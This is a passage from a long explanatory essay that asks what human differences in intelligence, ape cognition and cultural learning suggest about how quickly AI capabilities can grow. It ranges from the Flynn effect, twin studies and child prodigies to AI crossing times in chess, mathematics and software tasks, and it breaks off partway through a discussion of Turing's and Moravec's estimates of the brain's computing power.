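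The average IQ of whole populations also rose by about three points a decade in the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Genes cannot spread through a population fast enough to explain this. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) report in *The rule-dependence model explains the commonalities between the Flynn effect and IQ* that scores on Raven's matrices rose by five to seven points a decade, while reaction times and inspection times did not improve.

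People who became so much better at matrices without becoming faster had probably learned something. Armstrong and Woodley propose that scores rose most on tests that people can solve by finding a rule and reusing it. They ranked 14 tests by how much they depend on such rules, and the ranking correlated at about 0.60 with the size of the gain. With only 14 tests, the true correlation could be as low as 0.1, and they did the ranking themselves. Still, the idea fits the experiment in which a short video about the rules of matrices sharply raised scores.

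Learning need not be the whole explanation, because children also became healthier and better fed. The clearest evidence of how much that can matter comes from Romania, where the state kept thousands of children in bleak institutions into the 1990s and beyond. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children to stay in institutions or move to foster families. At four and a half, those who had stayed had an average IQ of about 73, those in foster care about 81, and local children who had never lived in an institution about 109. Mackes and colleagues (2020) later scanned young adults whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions, and found that the adoptees' brains were about 8.6% smaller than those of people adopted within Britain.

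### Heritable does not mean hardware

Romania's institutions probably reduced the capacity of the children in them. Bessis lists other environmental causes that act before or at birth, including alcohol, lead, infections and lack of oxygen. These children lacked more than a good method that a teacher could have taught them later. Evidence that environment affects intelligence is therefore not necessarily evidence that intelligence is learned strategy.

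The reverse mistake is more common. Imagine three countries. In the first, some people have genes for faster nerve fibres. In the second, some have genes that make them enjoy puzzles, so they practise for thousands of hours and learn better methods. In the third, some have genes that let them learn more from each example. If the genes have equally large effects in each country, identical twins could correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins at 0.51 in all three. Falconer's formula would then estimate heritability at 0.58 in all three, even though people differ in capacity in the first, strategy in the second and learning algorithm in the third.

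Even complete genomes and comparisons of siblings can show that a genetic variant raises scores without showing how. The sociologist Christopher Jencks gave an extreme example in the 1970s. If a country refused to send red-haired children to school, genes for red hair would lower reading scores and literacy would be partly heritable, even though the cause would be the lack of schooling rather than anything in the children's brains.

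William Dickens and James Flynn proposed in 2001 that small genetic advantages grow because people choose and attract environments that suit them. A child who finds reading slightly easier may read more, join a better class and make bookish friends. The final difference between this child and others is then mostly practice, but it counts as genetic in a twin study because an identical twin would probably have done the same. The proposal also explains how IQ can be highly heritable and still rise by 15 points in 50 years. If schools and jobs require more abstract thinking from everyone, the average score rises while people's ranking stays much the same.

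Researchers can learn something about hardware from genetic evidence when they combine it with a physical measurement, as in the sibling and genetic studies of brain size. However, many of the variants linked to higher IQ did not seem to enlarge the brain. High heritability is strong evidence against the version of the learned-strategy account in which anyone's ability depends only on the lessons they happen to get. Capacity, temperament and the learning algorithm all remain possible explanations.

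### Terman's children and the precocious mathematicians

Few people with high IQs do anything that others would call genius. In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began to follow about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of 140 or more. Many became professors, lawyers and doctors, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's team had tested as boys and turned down, each won the prize in physics.

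The story, a favourite of people who think IQ doesn't matter, is weaker evidence for that view than it seems. Suppose one person in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science and Terman's children were 100 times as likely to win as anyone else. We would still expect only 0.15 winners among 1,500 of them. The two rejected boys are better evidence, because they show that a high score on one childhood test isn't necessary for great work. But they might have scored higher on another day, and the test relied heavily on words.

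The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, gave children under 13 the SAT, an exam for university applicants. Among 320 children who scored in about the top 1 in 10,000 for their age, 44% had earned a doctorate by age 38, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even within the top 1%, those with the highest scores later published more research and earned more patents than those with the lowest.

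These results are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120, but they don't show what the ability was. A 12-year-old who does well on an exam for 17-year-olds may think unusually fast, may have spent years reading mathematics for pleasure, or may learn more than others from the same book. Such a score also brings opportunities, since the study helped some members find faster courses and good mentors.

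### Cases that each side claims

László Polgár, a Hungarian teacher, announced before he had children that parents could produce a genius in any field. He and his wife taught their three daughters at home, specialising in chess. Susan became a grandmaster and women's world champion, and Sofia became an international master. Judit became a grandmaster at 15, then the youngest ever, and later ranked eighth in the world. No one else has announced such a plan and succeeded so completely, and three future champions are very unlikely to have been born into the same family by chance.

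But all three sisters inherited their genes from the same two parents who taught them, and both parents were committed and able teachers. Polgár did not adopt a child and repeat the experiment. The sisters also reached different levels after similar training, as players with similar amounts of deliberate practice often do. Their success shows that intensive teaching can produce extraordinary players from some children, though not from just any child.

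Srinivasa Ramanujan seems to be the opposite case. He grew up poor in southern India, failed his college exams, and largely taught himself mathematics. In 1913 he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of theorems, some unlike anything Hardy had seen. By then he had spent about ten years working through a book that lists thousands of results with hardly any proofs, and had filled notebooks with his own results in the same style. Inborn talent may explain why he wanted to do this and why he got so much out of it, but he had still practiced for a decade.

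John von Neumann astonished other leading mathematicians with the speed of his mental arithmetic and the accuracy of his memory. He also had the advantage of a rich father, a Budapest banker who hired university mathematicians to tutor him. His calculating suggests unusual capacity, but Steve Faloon's memory for digits suggested the same, and it came from practice.

Bessis adds that Descartes, Einstein and Grothendieck all denied having any special gift and credited their habits of mind. Their testimony is weak evidence, because none of them could experience anyone else's mind to compare it with his own. All these cases are also weak evidence because biographers write about the children who succeeded, and nobody has counted the poor boys with a good mathematics book, or the bankers' sons with excellent tutors, who did not become notable.

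### Do brilliant children become brilliant adults?

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and famous composers. They claim that nearly 90% of the best young performers and the best adult performers are different people.

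The percentage depends on the counting method. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% did so again as adults. Of those who competed internationally as adults, 28% had done so as juniors. If 1,000 athletes competed internationally as juniors, 180 would do so again as adults, and those 180 would be 28% of about 643 adult competitors. About 1,463 people would then be in at least one group, with 180 of them, or 12%, in both. The "different people" are the other 88%, who were in only one group.

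This measure makes early success look less informative than it is. By the team's own figures, the odds of reaching an adult international championship were 49 times as high for athletes who had reached a junior one. Most adult champions come from the athletes who had not, but only because that group contains over 99% of all young athletes. The measure understates the link even more when the groups being compared differ in size. The review reports that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. High pay is a poor measure of genius, and even if every one of those children became a top earner, they would fill only a fifth of the places, leaving the two groups 80% different.

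The very best adult performers were often behind their closest rivals when young. Nobel laureates had less early impact than nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 62 points lower at 14 than those who later ranked fourth to tenth, although this comparison includes only 24 players. The best performers had also practised more in other fields. World-class athletes had played two other sports for nine years on average, and Nobel laureates had more outside interests and occupations than scientists who had won only national awards.

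Güllich and colleagues consider whether these results are statistical accidents. People who reach the top are all very good, and a narrow range of ability weakens correlations. They answer that this could hide a positive link between early and later performance but could not turn it into a negative one. They are right about the narrow range, but selection can also reverse a link if early success itself helps people get into the group. Suppose 400 scientists are split evenly among the four combinations of a strong or weak start and strong or weak later work, so that early and later performance are unrelated. A committee then considers only those with a strong start, strong later work, or both. Half of the early stars on its list did strong later work, but all of the slow starters did, because otherwise they would not be on the list. Within this group, a strong start looks harmful even though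 it had no effect on later work.

Prize nominations and places in national teams may well work like this, since reputation helps with both. The opposite patterns the team found in juniors and adults in many sports are harder to dismiss. In *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way*, a press release from the university RPTU, Güllich advises young people not to specialise too early. He may be right, but nobody assigned the athletes to other sports at random, and gifted and curious children might try more things anyway.

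One of the team's three explanations is that experience of several fields may teach people how to learn, so that they gain more from later practice in their own. If so, genius may consist partly of a very general learned strategy, of a kind that memory training and chess never produced. The other two explanations are that varied experience helps people find the field that suits them and that it protects them from burnout and injury. Neither requires any change in how people think.

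### Genius without one great gift

Great achievers often have unremarkable relatives, which is hard to explain with a simple theory of inheritance. The psychologist David Lykken proposed that genius depends on a rare combination of genes that has little effect unless it is complete, an idea he called emergenesis. If genius takes eight separate variants, and a brother has an even chance of sharing each one, he has one chance in 256 (2⁸) of sharing them all, while an identical twin would have all eight. A genius could then be born to ordinary parents and have ordinary children without needing a special environment.

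If combinations of genes matter, as the theory claims, identical twins should be more than twice as similar as fraternal twins. Shakeshaft's team found no sign of this in IQ, either in the whole sample (0.80 for identical twins against 0.51 for fraternal twins) or among the top 5% of scorers (0.70 against 0.48). Similarity between husbands and wives could hide such an effect, or it may appear only at rarer levels of intelligence. But these results count against emergenesis as an explanation of high intelligence, and the theory is now mainly applied to rarer achievements that need more than intelligence.

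Shockley, one of the boys Terman had missed, showed in 1957 how such achievements could arise. He had noticed that a few scientists in any laboratory publish many times as much as their colleagues, though they are not many times as clever. He suggested that publishing a paper requires a scientist to find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, be determined to submit the paper, and be willing to revise it. If output is the product of the eight abilities,

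P = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈,

someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. If the abilities merely added up, the same person would produce 1.5 times as much.

A combination of advantages can be rare even if each one is common. About 16% of people are at least one standard deviation above average in any one ability. If eight abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 2.5 million would be that good at all of them. When performance on each task multiplies, one weakness can also greatly reduce total output. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at seven of eight tasks but only a tenth as good at the last would produce only 1.7 times as much.

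Later theorists have found the same lopsided pattern in many fields, but it doesn't prove that Shockley's explanation is right. Success brings money, assistants and better colleagues, which can turn small differences into large ones even among people of equal ability. Shockley also counted papers, and a person can publish a lot without doing anything brilliant. He later promoted eugenics and false claims about race, which don't follow from his arithmetic.

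If he was roughly right, a genius could have an ordinary brain by most physical measures. A faster brain might help with two or three of the eight tasks. Writing well and knowing when to stop are largely learned, and persistence is partly heritable but isn't a form of capacity. The same product could come from genes, training or a mixture, so if one scientist produces 26 times as much as another, we can infer very little about how much their brains differ.

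## What do the gaps between apes, ordinary people and geniuses tell AI builders?

People differ too little in brain size and speed to show what a large increase in capacity would do. Other apes allow a wider comparison, because their brains are only about a third as large as ours and none of them has invented a number system. If the larger brain explains most of the difference in ability, AI developers can expect a great deal from larger machines. But if people are ahead mainly because they learn from one another, what a machine learns from may matter more than its size.

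### A scaled-up primate brain

An elephant's brain is about three times as large as a person's, so size alone can't explain human intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for the explanation in the number of neurons. Her laboratory developed a way to turn brain tissue into a uniform liquid of free-floating cell nuclei, making the nuclei much easier to count.

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that brains scale differently in rodents and primates. Brain mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 1.55 in rodents, but 1.06 in primates. A species with ten times as many neurons as another therefore has a brain 35 times as heavy if both are rodents, but only 11 times as heavy if both are primates. A rodent brain as heavy as a human's would have about 12 billion neurons, while a primate brain of that weight should have about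 93 billion. The human brain has about 86 billion, so by this count it is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up.

The total number of neurons can't be decisive either. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The capacity account therefore depends on the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people use for reasoning and language. Figures released with *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) give 16 billion cortical neurons for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. Pilot whales are an exception. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that these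 large dolphins have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as people.

Having two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee might be enough to produce language and mathematics. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability could grow much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it might jump at some threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, similarly argue that genetic changes increased people's overall capacity to process information and share it among memory, attention and learning. In an example from their work, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an animal has to remember at least four items to recognise the pattern ABAB. One that can hold only three will never see it, so a small increase in memory can produce what looks like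 a wholly new ability.

The example shows that more capacity could have made people different in kind, but not that it actually did. Some comparisons between species support the idea. In *Reading wild minds*, seven primate species played simple competitive games against people, and the species with larger brains were better at working out what their opponent would do. The size of their social groups made no difference.

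### Two-year-olds against apes

If a larger brain improves everything, children should beat apes at every kind of task by a similar margin. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction against a rival one, that young children are ahead only in the social skills they need to learn from others. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and choosing the larger of two amounts. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution they had just watched.

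| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tests with objects but twice as well on social tests. About half of that social lead comes from the copying test, which had only three trials. Without it, the children would still have a clear lead, with a social average of about 69% compared with about 49% for the chimpanzees.

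A defender of the capacity account can also object that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half. A child who matches them at that age, and then keeps improving for another fifteen years, may well have much more capacity. But the capacity account can't easily explain why the children's lead was so uneven. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, so social skill evidently doesn't just rise and fall with general ability. They also concede that the children did better on some physical tasks, such as finding a reward by the noise it made in a shaken cup. The human speciality might then be understanding hidden causes, such as other people's intentions.

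Later studies with similar tests have made brain size look even less important. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that macaques and baboons performed largely as well as great apes, despite having far smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported a similar result for ravens. The tasks may be too easy to show the benefits of a large brain, but the results don't support the claim that more neurons steadily produce more intelligence.

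### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes a different explanation from the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. Most of what a person can do, including counting to a hundred, is a learned strategy that someone else discovered. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, notes that Europeans struggled with Roman numerals for over a thousand years, and no clever Roman replaced them with anything like the Hindu-Arabic system.

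The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*. Nobody has genes for reading, but children who learn to read acquire a new mental mechanism as well as new facts. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds develop the same way. In her view, genes contribute only a friendlier temperament, an interest in faces and voices, and stronger general powers of learning and self-control. If she is right, some of what looks like a built-in learning algorithm is a learned strategy.

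The lead that Herrmann's team found in children aged two and a half could have come from this kind of learning. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's proposal that such learning begins in the first year of life. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore alone, but a human baby is alert long before it can crawl, so it spends months watching its caregivers and gets into the habit of learning from them.

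Even a modest advantage in learning from others can make a very large difference over many generations. Suppose each generation forgets a share ℓ of the skills its parents had and invents i new ones. The number of skills, K, stops growing when the losses equal the gains:

ℓK = i, so K = i/ℓ.

A population that invents ten skills per generation and forgets half of what it inherits will never have more than 20. If it forgets only 5%, it will eventually have 200, although its members are no more inventive.

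Apes do learn from one another. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* reports that chimpanzees learned a skill from others after failing to discover it on their own. So people may differ from apes in how well they copy rather than in whether they can, and the arithmetic shows why that difference could be enough to explain the gap.

But *Limits to Learning* goes too far when it puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none", because an animal needs a brain that can take in a culture to benefit from it. If culture were all that apes lacked, an ape raised among people should acquire it. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. She did well at first, sometimes better than the boy, but she never learned to speak. An ape's throat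 is poorly suited to speech, so this was an unfair test of language, but apes who learned signs did not go on to acquire grammar or arithmetic as children do.

### Brains and culture together

The evidence so far best fits the view that brains and culture spurred each other's growth. A large brain uses so much energy that it is an advantage only if there is plenty worth learning. Larger brains allow more knowledge to accumulate, which makes still larger brains worthwhile. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled this process mathematically to explain why our ancestors' brains more than tripled in size within a few million years.

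A model can show only that such a loop is possible, but the idea also predicts patterns in other species. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* cites research finding that primate species with larger brains tend to learn more from one another, live longer and invent more techniques. These correlations would also appear if large brains came first and culture followed.

Comparing two species of orangutan gives stronger evidence. Sumatran orangutans are sociable in the wild and have more chances to learn from others, while Bornean ones are more solitary. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of both in zoos, where they live in similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as we would expect if generations of social learning had favoured cleverer individuals. But with only two species,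 the cause might be some other difference between the islands, such as the food supply.

### What each account predicts for AI

If capacity made the difference, AI should keep improving as developers build larger systems, and new abilities may appear suddenly when a system passes a threshold like the one in the ABAB example. If culture made the difference, AI should improve quickly while it absorbs what people have written, then slow down as it nears the limit of what people know. On the joint account, size and knowledge each make the other more useful. A larger model can learn more from the same text, but there is little point in building one without new material for it to learn from.

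*Limits to Learning* argues that new knowledge comes from trial and error in the world, and that greater intelligence can't replace the trials. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days by playing against itself, but the essay treats Go as a special case. A program can generate as many practice games as it needs, whereas nobody can generate the results of a drug trial that way.

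That is a good reason to expect AI to advance more slowly in medicine than in Go. But the special case includes much more than board games, because a computer can also check whether a program runs or a formal proof is valid. AI systems have now proved theorems that no person had proved. AI can therefore go beyond what people already know, at least in fields where a machine can check its own work. In other fields, the speed of experiments may limit AI, as it limits people.

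*How Smart Are Humans?*, another online essay, uses the cultural account to argue that AI may not surpass people by much. It suggests that we may be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates and owe the rest of our lead to language. Language would then be a one-off gain that machines can't repeat, so we might get artificial geniuses but nothing incomprehensibly cleverer.

A reader of the essay replies that if sharing knowledge made people so powerful, machines should gain even more from it. A great physicist needs years to pass on even part of her skill to a student, while a developer can copy a trained model exactly. In the formula above, ℓ falls to zero and K never stops growing. This reply is persuasive about what AI systems could achieve together, even if none were much cleverer than a person. It also shows that apes are a poor model for AI, because apes were held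 back partly by learning so little from others, whereas a language model starts by learning from a large share of everything people have written.

### Is Einstein close to the village idiot?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the apes in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He puts the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, and complains that people imagine the two at opposite ends. They have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and any genetic differences between them are minor compared with those between either of them and a chimpanzee.

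If the human range is so narrow, AI should cross it quickly. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with an AI that takes ten years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, another ten to reach an ordinary person, and then perhaps a day to overtake Einstein.

Yudkowsky recalls that Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, disputed the scale in 2006, saying that Einstein belonged far off to the right of the diagram. The two may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's distances are differences in brain design, but people who put Einstein far ahead are usually thinking of what he could do. By that standard, the human range can be huge. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a year in which a third of the students who chose to enter the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American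 and Canadian undergraduates, scored zero, while one scored 100.

Even when we agree on a measure, the relative size of the gaps depends on whether we subtract scores or divide them. Alexander gives the example of the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size its body would predict. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of three against a factor of five).

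### Broken rocket cars

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that we can infer from this how fast AI will improve. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may have a broken fuel tank that someone could mend in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. An inventor whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour might conclude that it will soon match the fastest cars in the yard. But it lacks much of that design work, and adding it might take two centuries.

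In the same way, a person of low ability may have a damaged copy of an excellent design, while a weak AI may be built to the best design anyone has. Grace gives the extreme example of a dead brain, which closely resembles a living one. AI became more capable than a dead person long ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it was about to overtake living people.

Her biological explanation is mutational load, the stock of harmful mutations that everyone carries. Each generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes some of the old. If each person acquires U new mutations that affect the brain and selection removes a share s of the existing ones per generation, the average number n settles where

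sn = U, so n = U/s.

If each person gained one new mutation and 1% of existing mutations were removed each generation, people would carry about 100 on average. The number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √100, or 10. If every mutation lowered IQ by one point, this process alone would produce a standard deviation of 10 IQ points, two-thirds of the real one. These numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be for an engineer to improve the brain. We would see a wide range of intelligence whether it was easy or hard, so we can infer little about the difficulty from the range.

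It is less certain that mutations account for much of the range. Studies of complete genomes have found that very rare variants add almost nothing to the heritability of the average trait, and new mutations are rare by definition. Older harmful variants could still matter. But Grace is right that similar brains can differ in ability for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of design, and her argument against Yudkowsky needs only that point, even if mutations aren't the main cause.

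Grace's analogy fits today's AI less well than it fitted the AI of 2015. When a reader suggested at the time that computers might quickly become better copies of the same design, she answered that it would be strange to have a good design and only broken copies of it. But developers now routinely train one design at several sizes, and the small versions are much weaker than the large ones. Developers can move from a small version to a larger one by spending more on compute, with little new design work, which is more like mending a rocket car than inventing one.

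### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's records of how slowly game-playing programs had improved. He then tried to explain why programs could take so long to cross the range of human ability. He doubts that mutational load is a sufficient explanation, because it accounts for why people differ but not for why their differences should be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

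Alexander also considers whether people use only a small fraction of their brain's capacity for tasks like chess. A girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks, might build a calculator out of those blocks. It would manage a few operations a second on a machine capable of billions. A brain that evolved for moving through trees may play chess in a similarly roundabout way. Strong players would then be people who had found a way to use more of that capacity, as chess masters do when they recognise patterns of pieces at a glance, and differences in chess ability would mostly reflect learned strategy. Alexander himself objects that this explanation should not apply to driving, which uses the brain's natural skills in seeing and moving, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and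 the best.

Alternatively, Hofstadter may have been right that the human range is immense. Alexander imagines an IQ scale for all animals on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that gained 20 points every five years would take over 37 years to get from 50 to 200, but one that doubled its score every five years would take only ten. AI could therefore cross even a very wide human range quickly.

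As a rough check, he compares brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and range from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The largest human brain in the sample exceeds the smallest by nearly as much as the smallest exceeds a large chimpanzee's. This comparison is poor evidence about intelligence, since volume accounts for only about 6% of the differences in IQ among people. Herculano-Houzel also warns against applying relationships found across species to individuals. In her laboratory's preliminary data, rats with larger brains did not have more neurons.

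### How long machines took

Grace and her colleagues also looked at how long AI took to cross the human range. The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and the others from the group's pages on other tasks.

| Task | Human range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than anyone | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than anyone | Over 30 |
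| Go | Most of the range | About 25 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to strong professional | About 20 |
| Recognising images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |
| *Jeopardy!* (a television quiz) | Weaker champion to better than the best | 2 to 3 |

The two short times are not quite comparable with the rest. The quiz figure covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guesses that the whole range would have taken at least ten years.

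Chess has the most detailed record. Players have Elo ratings, and a player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points therefore means ten points for every one the opponent gets. Beginners are rated about 800 and the highest human rating is 2,882. Taken literally, the formula gives the champion about 160,000 points for each one the beginner gets.

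The first complete chess program, in 1957, played at about beginner level. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, a gain of about 43 points a year. By 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. Progress neither stalled nor jumped at the human level. The rates are approximate, because the 1957 rating comes from a graph without a source and programs mostly earn their ratings against one another, but programs clearly took decades to cross the range of human skill.

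A reader of Alexander's essay offers a good explanation for the slow pace. Early programs examined every sequence of moves up to a certain depth. If a player has about 30 possible moves in each position, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much calculation, so a computer a thousand times faster sees only about two moves further. The method was so inefficient that huge gains in capacity produced only small, steady gains in skill. Go programs had also improved slowly for decades. In September 2015 none had beaten a professional in an even game, but six months later AlphaGo, which used a better method, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

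AI progressed much faster in contest mathematics. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of 12,500 school competition problems, of which the best models they tested solved about 7%. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics solved about 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist solved 90%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in 2022 and OpenAI's o1 about 95% in 2024, so AI went from around the student's level to above the medallist's in about two years.

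The Olympiad itself, for the world's best school-age mathematicians, has six much harder problems. Google DeepMind's systems solved four of them in 2024, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five in 2025. In July 2026 AFP reported, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

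The AI evaluator METR measures practical tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on its tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

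This rate can be used to estimate roughly how many months AI would take to cross the human range. AI Impacts mentions a disputed claim that programmers differ tenfold in productivity. If a tenfold gain in productivity equaled a tenfold gain in time horizon, crossing the range would take log₂ 10, or 3.3, doublings, which is about a year. The equivalence is crude, because a short job that requires a brilliant idea can be harder than a long one. Even so, the estimate is far shorter than the 49 years that chess took.

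Yudkowsky was therefore wrong about the games in AI Impacts' records and closer to right about recent mathematics and programming. But his conclusion doesn't follow from the similarity of human brains, because the time AI needs to cross the human range depends on how fast AI is improving as well as how wide the range is. Human brains were as alike in 1957 as they are now, and AI has begun to cross whole ranges in years rather than decades mainly because it is improving faster. Developers can better predict the next crossing from the recent rate of progress on similar tasks than from comparing brains.

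### No single human level

Each of these records covers a single skill. Alexander's remaining explanation is that an AI can be far better than people at some parts of a job and far worse at others, so its average stays within the human range for years. Suppose a job requires ten skills, and AI crosses the human range in them one after another, taking two years for each. Each crossing is quick, but AI takes 20 years to go from matching the worst people at the first skill to beating the best people at all ten.

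Alexander still found it suspicious that the averages so often fell within the human range. A reader pointed out that people arrange contests with machines only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks such as spreadsheet calculations.

Herrmann's results show the same difficulty in apes. The chimpanzees were three times as likely as the children to use the stick but about a ninth as likely to copy a solution, so it makes no sense to ask whether a chimpanzee has reached the level of a two-year-old. METR finds that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but that doesn't mean they are at or above human level in general.

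An AI's weakest skill can matter more than its average. William Shockley suggested that a scientist's output is the product of eight abilities. If so, an AI ten times as good as a scientist at seven of them but useless at the eighth, such as choosing a problem worth solving, would produce nothing on its own. If the scientist did that part, the two together could produce ten million times as much as the scientist alone. Experiments and other delays would keep the real gain far smaller, but the example shows why a small improvement in the weakest skill could look from outside like a sudden leap in intelligence.

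## Does the brain's computing power show that hardware is no longer the obstacle?

The human brain is the only proven example of human-level general intelligence, so AI researchers have long compared computers with it. They argued about whether hardware or software was the obstacle long before any computer came close to the brain's computing power.

### From Turing to Moravec

Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and expected the problem of building a machine that could do this to be "mainly one of programming". He mentioned estimates of the brain's storage that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, but said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹. He thought the machines of his day could manage 10⁷. He saw little need for more speed, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than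 nerve cells.

Writing the program was the hard part. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he estimated that 60 people would need 50 years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits). He preferred to write a simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then teach it.

AI developers now do something similar, but Turing badly underestimated the hardware they would use. He compared one electronic part with one nerve cell, leaving out that billions of nerve cells work at the same time. His storage estimate was also too low for today's methods. GPT-3's 175 billion adjustable numbers take up about 2.8 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, nearly 3,000 times what he thought the game would need.

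Two founders of AI research were nevertheless confident that computers were fast enough. In *Basic Questions*, McCarthy thought that even the computers of 30 years earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. Minsky (1996), in *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"*, wrote that computers could already simulate minds if someone described those minds clearly enough for programmers. He thought people are resourceful because they have several ways to do everything and switch when one fails. In a 2007 interview with Discover, he said that five good programmers could probably build a machine that works this way in three to five years.

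Minsky never got the money to try, so nobody knows whether his design would have worked. In the same interview he dismissed neural networks as too simple to make much progress, but the most capable AI systems are now neural networks that use far more compute than he had. Their success counts against his judgement of what the field lacked, though it doesn't prove that a much smaller program couldn't work.

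McCarthy's student Hans Moravec came to the opposite view while trying to make robots see. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990. By the mid-1990s, expensive workstations were a hundred times faster, and robots began to do things that had been hopeless before, such as driving long distances at speed. The timing supports Moravec, although by then researchers also had decades of better ideas to draw on.

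To estimate how much power a robot would need, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects about a million edges and movements in each image and handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

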